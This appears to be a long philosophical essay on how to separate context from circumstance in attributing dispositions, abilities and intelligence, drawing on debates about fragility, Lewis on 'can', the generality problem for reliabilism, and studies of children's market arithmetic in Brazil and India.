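Even if Otto's morning intelligence and evening intelligence were two properties, they might still be two versions of the same thing, just as scarlet and crimson are different colours but both shades of red. Philosophers call red a determinable and its precise shades determinates. We can compare shades of red much as we compare heights.

Vetter points out that this model doesn't fit single-track dispositions. Nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over at the same time, but the same vase can have both the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8 newtons and the disposition to break under one of exactly 9. So these dispositions are not related to fragility as scarlet is to red.

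The model works better if we choose different precise properties, such as the lowest force that would break a vase. Ming's lowest breaking force is 5 newtons and Meissen's is 1. No vase can have two lowest breaking forces at once, so these properties exclude each other just as shades do. More generally, we could treat a full record of which blows and falls would break a glass as its precise way of being fragile. Each glass has exactly one such record at a time, however many conditions the record covers.

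If we describe Otto like this, his precise disposition is a pattern of success across mornings, evenings and everything else that varies, and he has the same pattern all day. So a property can be very precise without being tied to one occasion. But if we also included trips with and without the notebook in the same record, losing the notebook wouldn't change his disposition either. The comparison with colours shows how to include a circumstance in a single property, but not which circumstances to include.

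### Counting the falls

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a way to put such records in order in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They begin with some awkward objects, which Vetter describes in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* One is a sturdy concrete block that withstands almost anything but would break if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. The block isn't fragile, so breaking in one kind of fall is not enough for fragility. Another is a delicate crystal glass that would survive only one special kind of fall. The glass is fragile, so an object can be fragile without breaking in every kind of fall.

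Manley and Wasserman answer that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case is a scenario that specifies everything that could causally affect the response. One thing is more disposed than another to break when dropped if it would break in a larger proportion of the cases. They write "suitable" because "most" would be too demanding. A man may be disposed to become violent in the evening even if he does so on only one evening in three.

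Suppose we know whether a thin wine glass and a heavy tumbler would break in each of twelve falls. The tumbler is tougher, but it is heavy enough to break in a long fall, even onto carpet.

| Invented results: which would break? | Carpet | Wood | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 25 cm | Neither | Neither | Wine glass |
| From 50 cm | Neither | Neither | Wine glass |
| From 1 m | Neither | Wine glass | Both |
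| From 2 m | Tumbler | Both | Both |

The wine glass would break in six of the twelve falls and the tumbler in four, so the wine glass is more fragile. Whether either counts as fragile depends on the standard. Both do if a fragile glass must break in at least a third of the falls, but only the wine glass does if it must break in at least half.

Which glass counts as more fragile depends on which falls we include. Suppose we replace the single height of 2 metres with four heights, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, and both glasses behave at each of them as they did at 2 metres. Of the 21 falls we now have, the wine glass would break in 12 and the tumbler in 13. The tumbler now counts as the more fragile of the two, although neither glass has changed.

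We could try to avoid this by weighting the falls, so that four similar heights together count no more than one did before. We would then need a reason for the weights. In a kitchen with a stone floor, short falls onto stone might deserve most of the weight, and the wine glass would rank as more fragile. In a carpeted library with glasses on high shelves, the tumbler would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises both objections to Manley and Wasserman. Many factors are supposed to affect the weight of a case, including how close it is to what actually happens, and it is very hard to say how they combine. There are also infinitely many cases. Between any two heights there are infinitely many others, and in the mathematician's sense there are just as many heights between 1 and 2 metres as between 0 and 2, so counting cases doesn't give a proportion. We need another way to compare infinite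 sets, one that ordinary people could be relying on when they call a glass fragile.

Some comparisons survive this objection because they don't depend on counting. Meissen breaks under every blow that would break Ming, and under some gentler ones. However we weight the blows, Meissen is at least as fragile as Ming, and it is more fragile if the extra blows have any weight. The wine glass and the tumbler are different, because each breaks in some fall that the other survives. Otto with his notebook and Otto without it may be more like the two vases, at least if the notebook never hurts his chances. Fred and George, who each do well in a different world, are more like the two glasses.

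The word "suitable" causes another difficulty. Manley and Wasserman let the required proportion depend on the conversation, but Vetter asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. A fragile glass might break in 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1 per cent of all the situations it could be in, because glasses mostly stand safely in cupboards. If the required proportion can be almost anything between 0 and 100 per cent, it doesn't tell us much about what dispositions have in common.

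### Very specific cases and a general property

Vetter also asks how precisely we should describe each case, and the answer bears directly on the objection about Otto's morning and evening.

Suppose an object has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. On the usual reading of "would", the proportion of falls in which it would break is zero, because in each one it might survive. But surely it is fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter replies that we would then need one standard for how probable breaking must be in each case and another for how many cases must reach that probability.

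Vetter prefers maximally specific cases. Each case would be an entire possible history of the world, including the outcome of every chance event, with the falling object picked out in it. The object breaks in about 99 per cent of these histories and doesn't break in the rest.

Here the circumstances are as specific as possible, so two cases can differ just because a leaf landed in a different place on the other side of the world. The object still has a single fragility, which depends on how often it would break across all the cases. Otto could likewise have one disposition to find the museum even if every trip he made were unique, and it would be stronger or weaker depending on how often he would get there. A single failed trip would not show that he lacked the disposition, whereas the autofink test, taken strictly, doesn't allow for such bad luck.

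Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, characterises intelligence similarly. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is "often enough" general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive, so a lucky success or two doesn't count. Coelho Mollo admits that nobody can determine precisely, and certainly not in advance, what counts as often enough or as a different circumstance. We have to judge case by case whether calling a system intelligent is reasonable and informative. That is a sensible way to run a science, but it makes the boundaries of intelligence depend partly on what scientists find useful, and Barack and Jaegle need to avoid that kind of dependence.

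### The pianist on a camping trip

A pianist who is camping miles from the nearest piano has what philosophers call the general ability to play, but she lacks the specific ability, which is the ability to play here and now. Alfred Mele drew this distinction in 2003 by saying that he was able to play golf, although he hadn't for years, but wasn't able to play just then because he was in his office. John Maier and Sophie Kikkert's encyclopedia entry on abilities makes the same point with a tennis player who has no racket and is nowhere near a court.

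One way to relate general and specific abilities is to define the general ability in terms of specific ones. The pianist has the general ability if she would have the specific ability in a wide enough range of situations. Maier has defended a version of this idea that starts from what an agent is in a position to do at a given moment. Romy Jaster's version, in a 2020 book, is closer to Manley and Wasserman's account. Jaster holds that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to succeed. General and specific abilities then differ in which situations are relevant. We hold the campsite fixed when we ask whether the pianist can play there, but let her surroundings vary when we ask whether she can play at all.

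But we can't let them vary completely freely. Suppose we checked on the pianist at a hundred random moments in the year and found a piano within reach at ten of them. Even if she played perfectly each time, she would succeed in only 10 per cent of the situations. A beginner who usually had a piano nearby might do better. To measure her playing rather than her access to pianos, we have to count only situations with a piano. The presence of a piano is then part of the context, and the room and the time of day are variables.

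This gives the right answer for pianists because everybody knows that playing the piano requires a piano. It is less clear what finding one's way requires. If it requires a street grid, the woods don't count, and Wotto keeps his general ability when he gets lost there. If it means finding one's way anywhere, the woods count against both Wotto and Otto.

Philosophers also disagree about what role trying plays in having an ability. A pianist with crippling stage fright might play beautifully whenever she tried to play in public, but be unable to bring herself to try. If we count only the situations in which she tries, she seems to have an ability that she can never use. It also isn't obvious that general abilities are built from specific ones. One could instead treat the general ability as a skill the pianist has with or without a piano, and define a specific ability as that skill plus an opportunity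 to use it. The pianist at the campsite and I both lack the specific ability to play there, but if someone delivered a piano, only she would gain it.

### Speaking Finnish

A different answer is that only the meaning of "can" shifts, and the pianist does not have two abilities. David Lewis took this view in a 1976 paper about time travel. As Garrett (2026) states the theory in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, a person can do something relative to certain facts if and only if those facts are compatible with the person's doing it.

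Lewis had never learned Finnish. He could speak it relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, whereas an ape could not. He couldn't speak it relative to a larger set of facts that included his lack of training. Both claims were true of him at once because the conversation determines which facts count. A doctor examining his throat might say that he could speak any human language, while someone who needed an interpreter in Helsinki would say that he couldn't speak Finnish. In the same way, the pianist at the campsite can play relative to her training, but not relative to a set of facts that also includes the lack of a piano.

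On this view, we don't need to posit extra bearers. There is one pianist with one set of skills, and people say different things about her because they are considering different facts. The same would go for Otto in the morning and in the evening.

Garrett argues that the theory is wrong as it stands. He takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible, and there is no contradiction in someone speaking Finnish without having learned it. So the theory wrongly implies that Lewis could speak Finnish even when we hold his lack of training fixed. Perhaps we could repair this by asking what is compatible with the facts given how people actually acquire languages. But Garrett also objects that his speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Trump is President, so relative to that fact he can speak Finnish, which is absurd. Lewis could reply that no sensible conversation about someone's languages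 would hold only that fact fixed. That seems right, but the theory then depends a good deal on choosing the facts well.

James Van Cleve objected that a man facing a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape. According to Lewis, he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is no further fact about whether he can escape. Garrett thinks Lewis would have accepted this. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because there is little doubt about which facts matter to the man. He wants to know about his legs, the crocodile's speed and the height of the nearest tree. Questions about intelligence rarely have such a clear purpose. When someone asks whether Fred is more intelligent than George, it isn't obvious what they want the answer for.

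Lewis later sketched another account in notes discovered after his death. Garrett reports that on this account, someone is able to do something if there are no obstacles to doing it. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". The missing piano is an obstacle, since the pianist would still have no piano if she had pitched her tent ten metres to the left. A sneeze that spoils one bar of a sonata is not an obstacle, since a slight change in circumstances would have avoided it.

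This suggests a rule for Otto that neither Lewis nor Garrett proposes. We could treat a circumstance as part of the context when its effect on his performance would persist through small changes in everything else. By this rule, losing the notebook would probably change his context, and a badly timed traffic light would not. The rule wouldn't settle every case, because a slight but steady effect of darkness would also persist. We would also need to decide what counts as a small change. Garrett argues that the account fails for some ordinary inabilities, such as his inability to sit and stand at the same time, where nothing seems to get in the way.

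### Who counts as smart

Curry applies the same general strategy to "smart". On his definition, what counts as smart depends on which problems the speaker thinks are worth solving, and people who use the word are not speculating about mechanisms in anyone's head.

Curry's most vivid evidence comes from a study by Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where more than 95 per cent of the children had parasitic illnesses. The children treated themselves and others with herbal medicines. Sternberg and Grigorenko tested their knowledge and use of these remedies, and also gave them standard intelligence tests. Skill with the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary in English, the language of their schools. Many families saw little value in Western schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices.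 Curry says that someone in Usenge might explain a child's constant reading by saying that she had always seemed a bit dull.

An American teacher and a master craftsman in Usenge could thus rank the same two children in opposite orders. If Curry is right, they may agree about what each child can do but disagree about which problems matter. He treats the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century similarly. You probably have a higher IQ than your grandparents, but that doesn't make you smarter in every sense, because they trained their minds on different problems.

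The study doesn't show that Curry's theory of what the word means is right, because the teacher and the craftsman might have the same mental quality in mind and disagree about what is good evidence for it. But the example does show that whether people call someone intelligent can change without any change in the person. A child who knows her remedies would still know them if she moved to Ohio, though her teachers there might not call her smart for it.

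Barack and Jaegle consider this kind of view, though not Curry's version. They accept that it may handle many of their examples but don't think it is enough, because Otto without Manhattan fails the autofink test whatever anyone is talking about. They add that animals often build the settings they depend on, as beavers build dams.

This reply doesn't seem to refute the rival view. Someone who follows Lewis can agree that the street grid is real and that Otto would be lost without it. On this view, the conversation only determines whether we take the grid into account when we say what he can do. To show that the grid is part of what has the ability, Barack and Jaegle need the autofink test, and the pianist is a good reason to doubt it. She won't play at the campsite, however much anyone begs her to, because there is no piano. By the test, either she doesn't have the ability to play or it belongs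 to something larger, such as the pianist together with a piano. But her music school diploma certifies that she herself can play, and it remains valid when she goes camping.

Barack and Jaegle don't treat glasses this way either. They say we learn about a glass's fragility by seeing how it responds in a vast range of conditions, such as falling off a countertop or being hit with a hammer, but they don't conclude that the fragile thing is the glass together with the floor. If a glass stays fragile when it is moved from the kitchen to the library, it is hard to see why Otto can't keep his sense of direction when he goes from the city to the woods, even if it is of little use to him there.

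Barack and Jaegle do have a case that seems more favourable to them, in which an agent performs a large set of tasks in setting X and almost none in setting Y. They say that we can't call such an agent intelligent without qualification, and that "A is intelligent" is short for "A-in-X is intelligent". But a follower of Lewis would also say that the sentence is incomplete until we supply a setting. The two sides would then agree on every prediction of what the agent will do in X and Y, and differ only over whether the setting is part of what we are describing or of how we describe it.

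The second option makes it much easier to tell context from circumstance. If we are discussing how well Otto gets around Manhattan with his notebook, the city and the notebook are part of the context because we have fixed them, and the time of day is a variable because we haven't. Another conversation could fix the time of day too, without any change in Otto. Barack and Jaegle can't make the distinction this way, because their thesis is not about words.

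## Smith's maple tree and the right description of a belief-forming process

Philosophers who study knowledge have spent more than forty years looking for a similar division, and most of them also want one that holds regardless of what anyone is talking about. They need it for process reliabilism, the theory Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. On this theory, careful looking produces justified beliefs and wishful thinking doesn't, because only careful looking usually leads to true ones.

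The problem is the phrase "the kind of process". In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. She has good eyesight and can recognize a maple, so her belief is justified. Light from the tree reached her eyes, events in her brain followed, and she formed the belief. That exact sequence happened only once. Reliability is a tendency, so we can't say how reliable the sequence was until we say what kind of process it was an instance of.

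Smith's belief-forming process was an instance of seeing, of identifying a tree, of judging by the shape of a leaf, and of forming a belief indoors in the daytime. It was also an instance of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window is solid. People are generally bad at that, because most solid obstructions aren't transparent. The process fits endlessly many other descriptions, each with its own rate of success. The generality problem is how to determine which description matters.

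If a description of a belief-forming process fits only one event, the process is perfectly reliable when the belief is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false. The same problem arose for Otto when each trip counted as a separate context. But if the description is as broad as "seeing", an expert's careful look and a drunk's glance in the dark count as equally reliable.

### Common sense, science and conversation

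Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. It must be principled, so we can't choose a description case by case to get the answer we want. They compare doing so to explaining that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then deciding which horses were suitable after seeing who won. It must also give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. And it must remain faithful to reliabilism. If we sorted all processes into "believing on good evidence" and "believing on bad evidence", the verdicts might be plausible, but they would depend on the quality of the evidence rather than the reliability of the process.

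There are too many common-sense descriptions of the process that formed Smith's belief, and most are too broad. "Glancing hastily" is too broad, for example, because a hasty glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves.

Science also offers too many descriptions of each process. William Alston suggested that only one of them is psychologically real. Conee and Feldman reply that a pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and that all three descriptions are physically real. Similarly, Smith's disposition to recognise maples by their leaves is part of her broader disposition to tell trees apart, and she exercises both at once.

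We could insist on the narrowest description, which includes every feature that helped to cause the belief. This gives one answer per belief, but often the wrong one. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones counts the notches on the edge of an elm leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, then forming that belief from that look never leads to error. By this standard, Jones would be as justified as someone who knows what elms look like.

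Conversation sometimes settles which description of a process is the right one. If the owner of an old car has just listed three ways of starting it (rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before turning the key), we know what she means when she calls the one she used reliable. But people seldom list ways of forming beliefs before saying that Smith knows there is a maple outside. They may also have the wrong process in mind. Someone who thinks Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light may deny that she knows what it was, when she actually recognised its song. Whether she knows depends on the process she used, whatever the speaker had in mind. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

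Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, is more hopeful and treats the problem as partly an experimental question about how often people agree when they judge reliability. Widespread agreement would help a theory of what we mean by "justified". It would be less useful to Barack and Jaegle, who want to know which systems are intelligent rather than which ones people agree to call intelligent.

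### Beebe's rule and how it collapses

James Beebe's 2004 statistical solution has two parts (Dutant and Olsson, *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, 2013). Under the first, two events can belong to the same relevant type only if they solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic design. This rules out a description as loose as "seeing", but still allows "seeing by this procedure on a Wednesday".

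The second part of Beebe's rule is meant to exclude irrelevant details, such as the fact that it was Wednesday. A feature is statistically relevant to a type of process if dividing the type by that feature changes the probability of a true belief. A type is homogeneous if no feature is statistically relevant to it. The rule selects the broadest homogeneous type that the event belongs to. So we divide Smith's process by how good the light was and how close the tree was, because those affect how often people get the species right, but not by the day of the week.

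This rule would be attractive for Barack and Jaegle. A parameter would be any circumstance that changes Otto's probability of reaching the museum. Beebe means the real probabilities, not our estimates of them, so Otto wouldn't acquire new contexts just because someone had collected more data.

But Dutant and Olsson prove that the rule makes a belief justified if and only if it is true. Suppose that Smith's belief is true, and let T be the type that the rule selects. Consider all the instances of T that produced true beliefs. There is at least one, Smith's, and as a group they are 100 per cent reliable, since we left out all the failures.

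If T as a whole were less than 100 per cent reliable, say 90 per cent, then belonging to the group of successes would raise the probability of a true belief from 90 per cent to 100. That would make membership a statistically relevant feature, so T would not be homogeneous and the rule would not have selected it. T must therefore be 100 per cent reliable, and Smith's belief is justified.

If her belief is false, the instances of T that produced false beliefs form a group with a reliability of zero. If T had a higher reliability, we could divide it into this group and the rest, and again the rule would not have selected it. So T has a reliability of zero and the belief is unjustified. The rule can avoid both results only by selecting no type at all, which doesn't solve the problem either. The requirement about procedures doesn't help, because if a type meets it, so does every part of that type.

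A gambler who believes out of wishful thinking that his horse will win would thus have a justified belief whenever the horse won. Otto's trips would likewise split into successes and failures, because "being a trip on which he arrives" changes the probability of arriving.

Using the outcome to divide the cases seems like cheating. Beebe borrowed his rule from Wesley Salmon's work on probability but left out Salmon's restriction against doing this. Dutant and Olsson put the restriction back and find that a related problem remains. Suppose Smith is bad at identifying trees and calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is usually right when she is near maples, so "being near maples" is statistically relevant, and it doesn't mention whether her belief is true. The rule would therefore place her belief in a reliable type, although her method is bad. We could forbid that feature too, but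 then we would have to deal with "being where there were maples a few seconds ago" and "being near maple DNA". The problem persists because the rule measures how likely Smith was to be right on that occasion, and a bad method can be likely to succeed when the surroundings happen to suit it.

This is a more serious problem for an account of intelligence than the original collapse. The street grid makes Otto likely to succeed even when he turns at random, just as the maples make Smith likely to be right. A reliabilist doesn't want to give Smith credit for the maples. Barack and Jaegle think the grid is part of what navigates, so they want to give Otto-in-Manhattan, rather than Otto, credit for it.

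Dutant and Olsson also try ignoring small effects. Suppose a feature counts only if it changes the reliability of a type by at least 20 percentage points. Successes then no longer split a type that is 90 per cent reliable, because they are only 10 points more reliable than the whole type. But failures still split it, because they are 90 points less reliable. Any type with both successes and failures differs from one of the two groups by at least 50 points, so it always splits unless we ignore effects of up to 50 points.

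Their last complaint is that the rule may not select a unique type. Suppose a process works whenever the light is good or the tree is close, and fails only when neither is true. A belief formed close up in good light then belongs to two homogeneous types, "close up" and "in good light", and neither contains the other. This complaint seems less damaging, because the two types must be equally reliable. Their overlap is part of both, and no part of a homogeneous type can differ in reliability from the whole. It wouldn't matter which type we chose, unless some further restriction prevented us from considering the overlap.

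In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2018), Kampa accepted that Dutant and Olsson had refuted Beebe but argued that a different statistical rule could work. Jeffrey Tolly rejected Kampa's rule in 2021.

### Algorithms, parameters and Tuesdays

In *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), Lyons offered a solution based on what affects the process rather than what affects its success. On this account, two events are of the same type if they use the same algorithm with all the same parameter values.

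An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. People can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, by adding one number to itself repeatedly, or by working digit by digit, as children learn at school. All three methods give the same answers, but they are different algorithms. Psychologists already draw distinctions of this kind. They think, for example, that we can read a word aloud either by recalling it whole or by sounding out its letters.

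For Lyons, a parameter is a general psychological variable that systematically affects how the algorithm runs. Likely examples are attention, mood, tiredness and the contrast of the image on the retina. Changing a parameter's value gives a different process of the same general kind, just as in curve fitting it gives a different curve of the same family. Smith might use the same algorithm at noon and at dusk, but in poor light it would have worse information to work with, so the process would be of a different type and probably less reliable.

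To keep parameters from multiplying, Lyons counts only variables that figure in psychological laws. There are presumably laws about how mood and lighting affect what people perceive or how they reason, but none about Tuesdays or being in Cambridge. There is also no law about how the mind processes true beliefs as such, because whether a belief is true doesn't affect the steps that lead to it. This gives Lyons a reason, independent of saving the theory, not to divide processes into successes and failures.

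Algorithms could multiply too, because we can represent any algorithm as a list of inputs paired with outputs and cut that list in two. The algorithm for recognising animals would become one for dogs and one for cats, and then one for each picture of a dog. Lyons prevents this by looking at the mechanism that carries out the algorithm. An algorithm counts as one if no part of the mechanism could do part of the job alone. If no brain injury could destroy someone's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying her ability to recognise cats, then she recognises both with the same algorithm. Lyons thinks we probably do use the same algorithm for dogs and cats, but may well use a separate one for faces.

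By this standard, Smith's process is an algorithm for recognising natural objects by sight, with particular values for the size and contrast of the image, the sharpness of her vision, and much else. None of Conee and Feldman's descriptions of it is right. The window belongs in the description only if it affects what she sees, for example because it is stained or frosted. Jones and his magic number are no longer a problem, since his procedure differs from the expert's and would presumably go wrong with many other trees.

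Suppose a birdwatcher uses one algorithm for every species but, without knowing it, identifies some more reliably than others. If no psychological law mentions those species, the account has the surprising implication that all her beliefs about birds are equally justified. Lyons defends this with the example of someone who "multiplies" by adding. He gets the right answer for 2 × 2, but his method is bad, so he isn't justified in believing it. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to define a process by the cases in which it happens to work.

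### What the laws would do for Otto

Barack and Jaegle lack a reason to treat some features as parameters that doesn't depend on the inquirer's purposes. Lyons comes closer than anyone else discussed so far to providing one. Purposes still have some influence, since Lyons admits that the theory uses psychology rather than, say, neuroscience because of an interest in justification. But after that choice, the laws determine which variables count, and nobody can adjust them to suit a particular case.

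When Otto adds a line to his notebook, he has more to read but presumably reads it in the same way. Lyons holds that a difference in content alone, such as seeing a dog rather than a cat, doesn't make a different process. A change in the time on the clock doesn't either. Losing the notebook probably does change the process, because looking up a route and wandering until the museum appears are different procedures. These are the answers Barack and Jaegle want.

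But Otto may also be more tired in the evening, and tiredness is a parameter. The new line may matter too, because Lyons counts the number of distracting items among the likely parameters, and a longer list gives Otto more to search through. If parameters can vary continuously, hardly any two trips will have exactly the same values, so almost every trip will again have its own type.

Lyons has two replies to this. The first is to group the values into ranges, so that slightly tired and very slightly tired count as the same. He thinks we could fix the ranges in advance, but does not say how wide they should be. The second is that a process can have a tendency even if it happens only once. If someone makes a coin, flips it once and destroys it, we don't have to conclude that it was biased. Similarly, a type with one actual instance still has many possible ones, and its reliability depends on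 how those would turn out.

The second reply helps Barack and Jaegle with part of the objection. Even if Otto's intelligence this evening is unlike any other in history, it can still be a stronger or weaker tendency than another. But we would have only one trip from which to estimate it.

We also mostly don't know the laws. Lyons acknowledges this, and relies on examples where it seems clear enough whether there is a law. Not knowing the laws is a serious problem for a researcher who has to decide now whether two tests took place in the same context. It needn't trouble someone who claims only that there is a fact about which contexts are distinct, since that fact could be undiscovered.

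The largest gap in Lyons's theory concerns the environment. Lyons points out that a process's reliability depends on where someone uses it as well as on the process itself, and that a full theory would also need a way of sorting environments. Lyons doesn't try to settle whether a process is reliable here if it works near some rocks but fails a few feet away, or if it would fail only several miles away or on another planet. The theory is about what has the reliability, and reliabilists disagree about which environments to measure it in.

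That leaves out most of what Barack and Jaegle mean by context. If Otto without his notebook turns at random in Manhattan and then does the same in the woods, he may be using one algorithm with the same parameters. He succeeds in Manhattan and fails in the woods because of the streets. Lyons could describe this as one process that is reliable in Manhattan and unreliable in the woods, and a defender of the agent-alone view would say the same. Barack and Jaegle can't set the environment aside this way, because they think it is part of what is intelligent.

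Perhaps they could extend the rule to count a feature of the surroundings as a parameter if it figures in a law about how agents perform. The street grid might qualify, if laws connect street layout to how well people find their way, but so might rain, crowds and roadworks. We would also have to say which science the laws should come from, since no single science covers Otto, his notebook and Manhattan in the way Lyons expects psychology to cover the processes in Smith's head. Lyons allows that mental processes might extend into the world, as some theorists think they do. But on a stricter version of the theory, which Lyons adopts partly for illustration, everything that counts must be inside the person. The light in the garden would then matter only through its effect on what Smith's eyes take in.

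### Which cases to count

Even a perfect description of the process would not settle which of its uses to count when judging its reliability. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting, which is more accurate now than before modern instruments and might become less accurate if the climate grows more erratic. Whether it is reliable depends on which years we include. Frise considers five ways of choosing them and argues that all five have implausible results. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, raises the further question of when a process begins, since one belief can be the end of several overlapping processes of different lengths, which may not be equally reliable.

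Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, develops the point about range with a case that Lyons's theory handles badly. A woman who can't see a picture believes that it contains a dog because a computer tells her so. Programs of this kind can be right more than 90 per cent of the time on pictures like those used to develop them, but they do badly over the full range of possible pictures. In one study, a program that recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions misidentified them in about 97 per cent of possible positions, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

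Whatever the picture, the woman reads the program's answer and accepts it, and the program follows the same steps. So by Lyons's rule there is one type of process, and it is unreliable when measured over every possible picture. Buijsman thinks people can still get justified beliefs from such programs when they use them on the right sort of picture. On this view, the solution is to keep the broad type but measure its reliability over a smaller range of inputs, which depends on what the person came to believe and on which inputs are similar to the actual one.

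The choice of group could make a large difference to measured accuracy. Buijsman cites a test of programs that classified faces as male or female. Accuracy was about 99 per cent for white men, but as low as 65.3 per cent for the group on which the programs did worst. A single score for everybody would be too low for white men and too high for the other group.

Buijsman has to avoid making the range so small that adding becomes a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2. He therefore requires that a range have some minimum size and that we not choose it because the process does well there. Both requirements are sensible, but neither defines what makes two inputs similar. Buijsman mentions that changing a single pixel can sometimes make a program give a completely different answer. The two pictures look alike to us, but if we count them as similar, the same range contains a success and a failure. If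 we count them as different because the program treats them differently, we bring back the problem with Beebe's rule.

The generality problem remains open. PhilArchive's bibliography on it lists 49 works, the most recent dated one from 2023, and its introduction says it is not yet settled whether any proposed solution is satisfactory.

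## Children who can calculate in the market but not in school

Otto, Smith and the pianist are invented, so we can only guess how much a change of setting would affect them. Researchers have measured this effect in arithmetic. Many children who sell food in the street markets of Brazil and India work out prices and change almost without error, but get simple sums wrong when they are presented as school exercises.

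### Five street sellers in Recife

In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods such as coconuts and lemons in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil. The children had one to eight years of schooling.

Researchers posed as customers and asked children 63 questions about prices and change. Within a week, they gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test based on problems that child had already solved in the street. Together, the tests included 61 word problems, such as what Maria should pay for some bananas, and 38 bare sums, such as 105 + 105. The children got 98.2 per cent of the street questions right, 73.7 per cent of the word problems and 36.8 per cent of the bare sums.

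One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer asked for four, the child said that three cost 105, added 30 to get 135, and added 5 to get 140. On the formal test, the same child had to multiply 35 by 4 and got 200. The child multiplied 5 by 4 and carried the 2, but added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of after.

With only five children, chance could produce a large difference in scores. But the lowest street score was higher than the highest score on the bare sums, which would be unlikely by chance alone. The evidence on word problems is weaker, because those scores did not differ from the street scores by a statistically significant amount.

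### Markets and schools in Kolkata and Delhi

Forty years later, a team including the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025), they tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school. The team compared them with 471 children from schools near the Delhi markets, almost none of whom had ever handled a sale.

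Undercover buyers went to the working children's stalls and asked for unusual amounts of two goods. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. If the child gave a wrong total, the buyer asked the child to check it. In Kolkata, between 95 and 98 per cent of the 201 children got each of three sales right by the second try. But only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, although most had stayed at school long enough to learn how.

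In Delhi, the researchers also set up a pretend market in classrooms, with plastic goods and plastic money, so that the school children could act as sellers.

| Correct answers in Delhi | Working children | School children | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sales, 2017 (pretend for school children) | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% | Allowed |
| Five imaginary sales, 2017 | 76% | 96% | Allowed |
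| Written division, 2017 | 15% | 56% | Allowed |
| Sales, 2022–24 (pretend for school children) | 85% | 10% | Not for school children |
| Subtraction and division read aloud, 2022–24 | 45% | 59% | Allowed |
| Story about a shopping trip, 2022–24 | 36% | 1% | Not allowed |

In the story, a boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market. A kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees there and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90, and he buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to say how much money he had left (137 rupees).

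Duflo told MIT News that the school children do worse when they go from an abstract problem to a concrete one, and that the market children do the opposite. The table suggests a slightly more complicated pattern, since the school children did very well on imaginary sales, which are concrete, when they had paper and unlimited time, but badly when they had to do several steps in their heads.

The school children's written work helps explain this. On the untimed exercises, they wrote down an average of 102 numbers and 22 operations each. Some turned 24 × 8 into a sum of eight 24s, and others made tally marks and counted them. These methods can give the right answer, but they are far too slow for a market stall.

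### What the controls excluded

The working children calculated what customers owed rather than simply remembering it. The buyers had asked for unusual quantities, and 88 per cent of the Delhi children could still work out the amount owed when the researchers changed the price of something they sold. In Delhi, only 2 per cent got help from someone at the stall, one child used a calculator, and none wrote anything down.

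The researchers offered some working children 10 rupees for each correct answer and let some school children exchange tokens for gifts, but neither group did detectably better than children without an incentive. The working children still did poorly when the problems were read aloud, and only 11 per cent of those in Delhi could do division in that form.

The evidence on stress is weaker. The team tried to put some of the working children at ease by starting with market problems, encouraging them, or both. None of these treatments improved their subtraction, but only one clearly reduced measured stress, and the results don't rule out a modest benefit.

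The researchers could not assign children at random to work in a market. The Delhi school children had reached a higher grade, on average, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Comparing 97 per cent on sales with 15 per cent on written division is also flawed, since a seller mostly multiplies, adds and subtracts. In Delhi, the team accepted market answers that a child had rounded to a convenient figure, as shopkeepers do. This was reasonable, and they applied the same rule to the pretend sales, but school tests are less likely to accept rounded answers.

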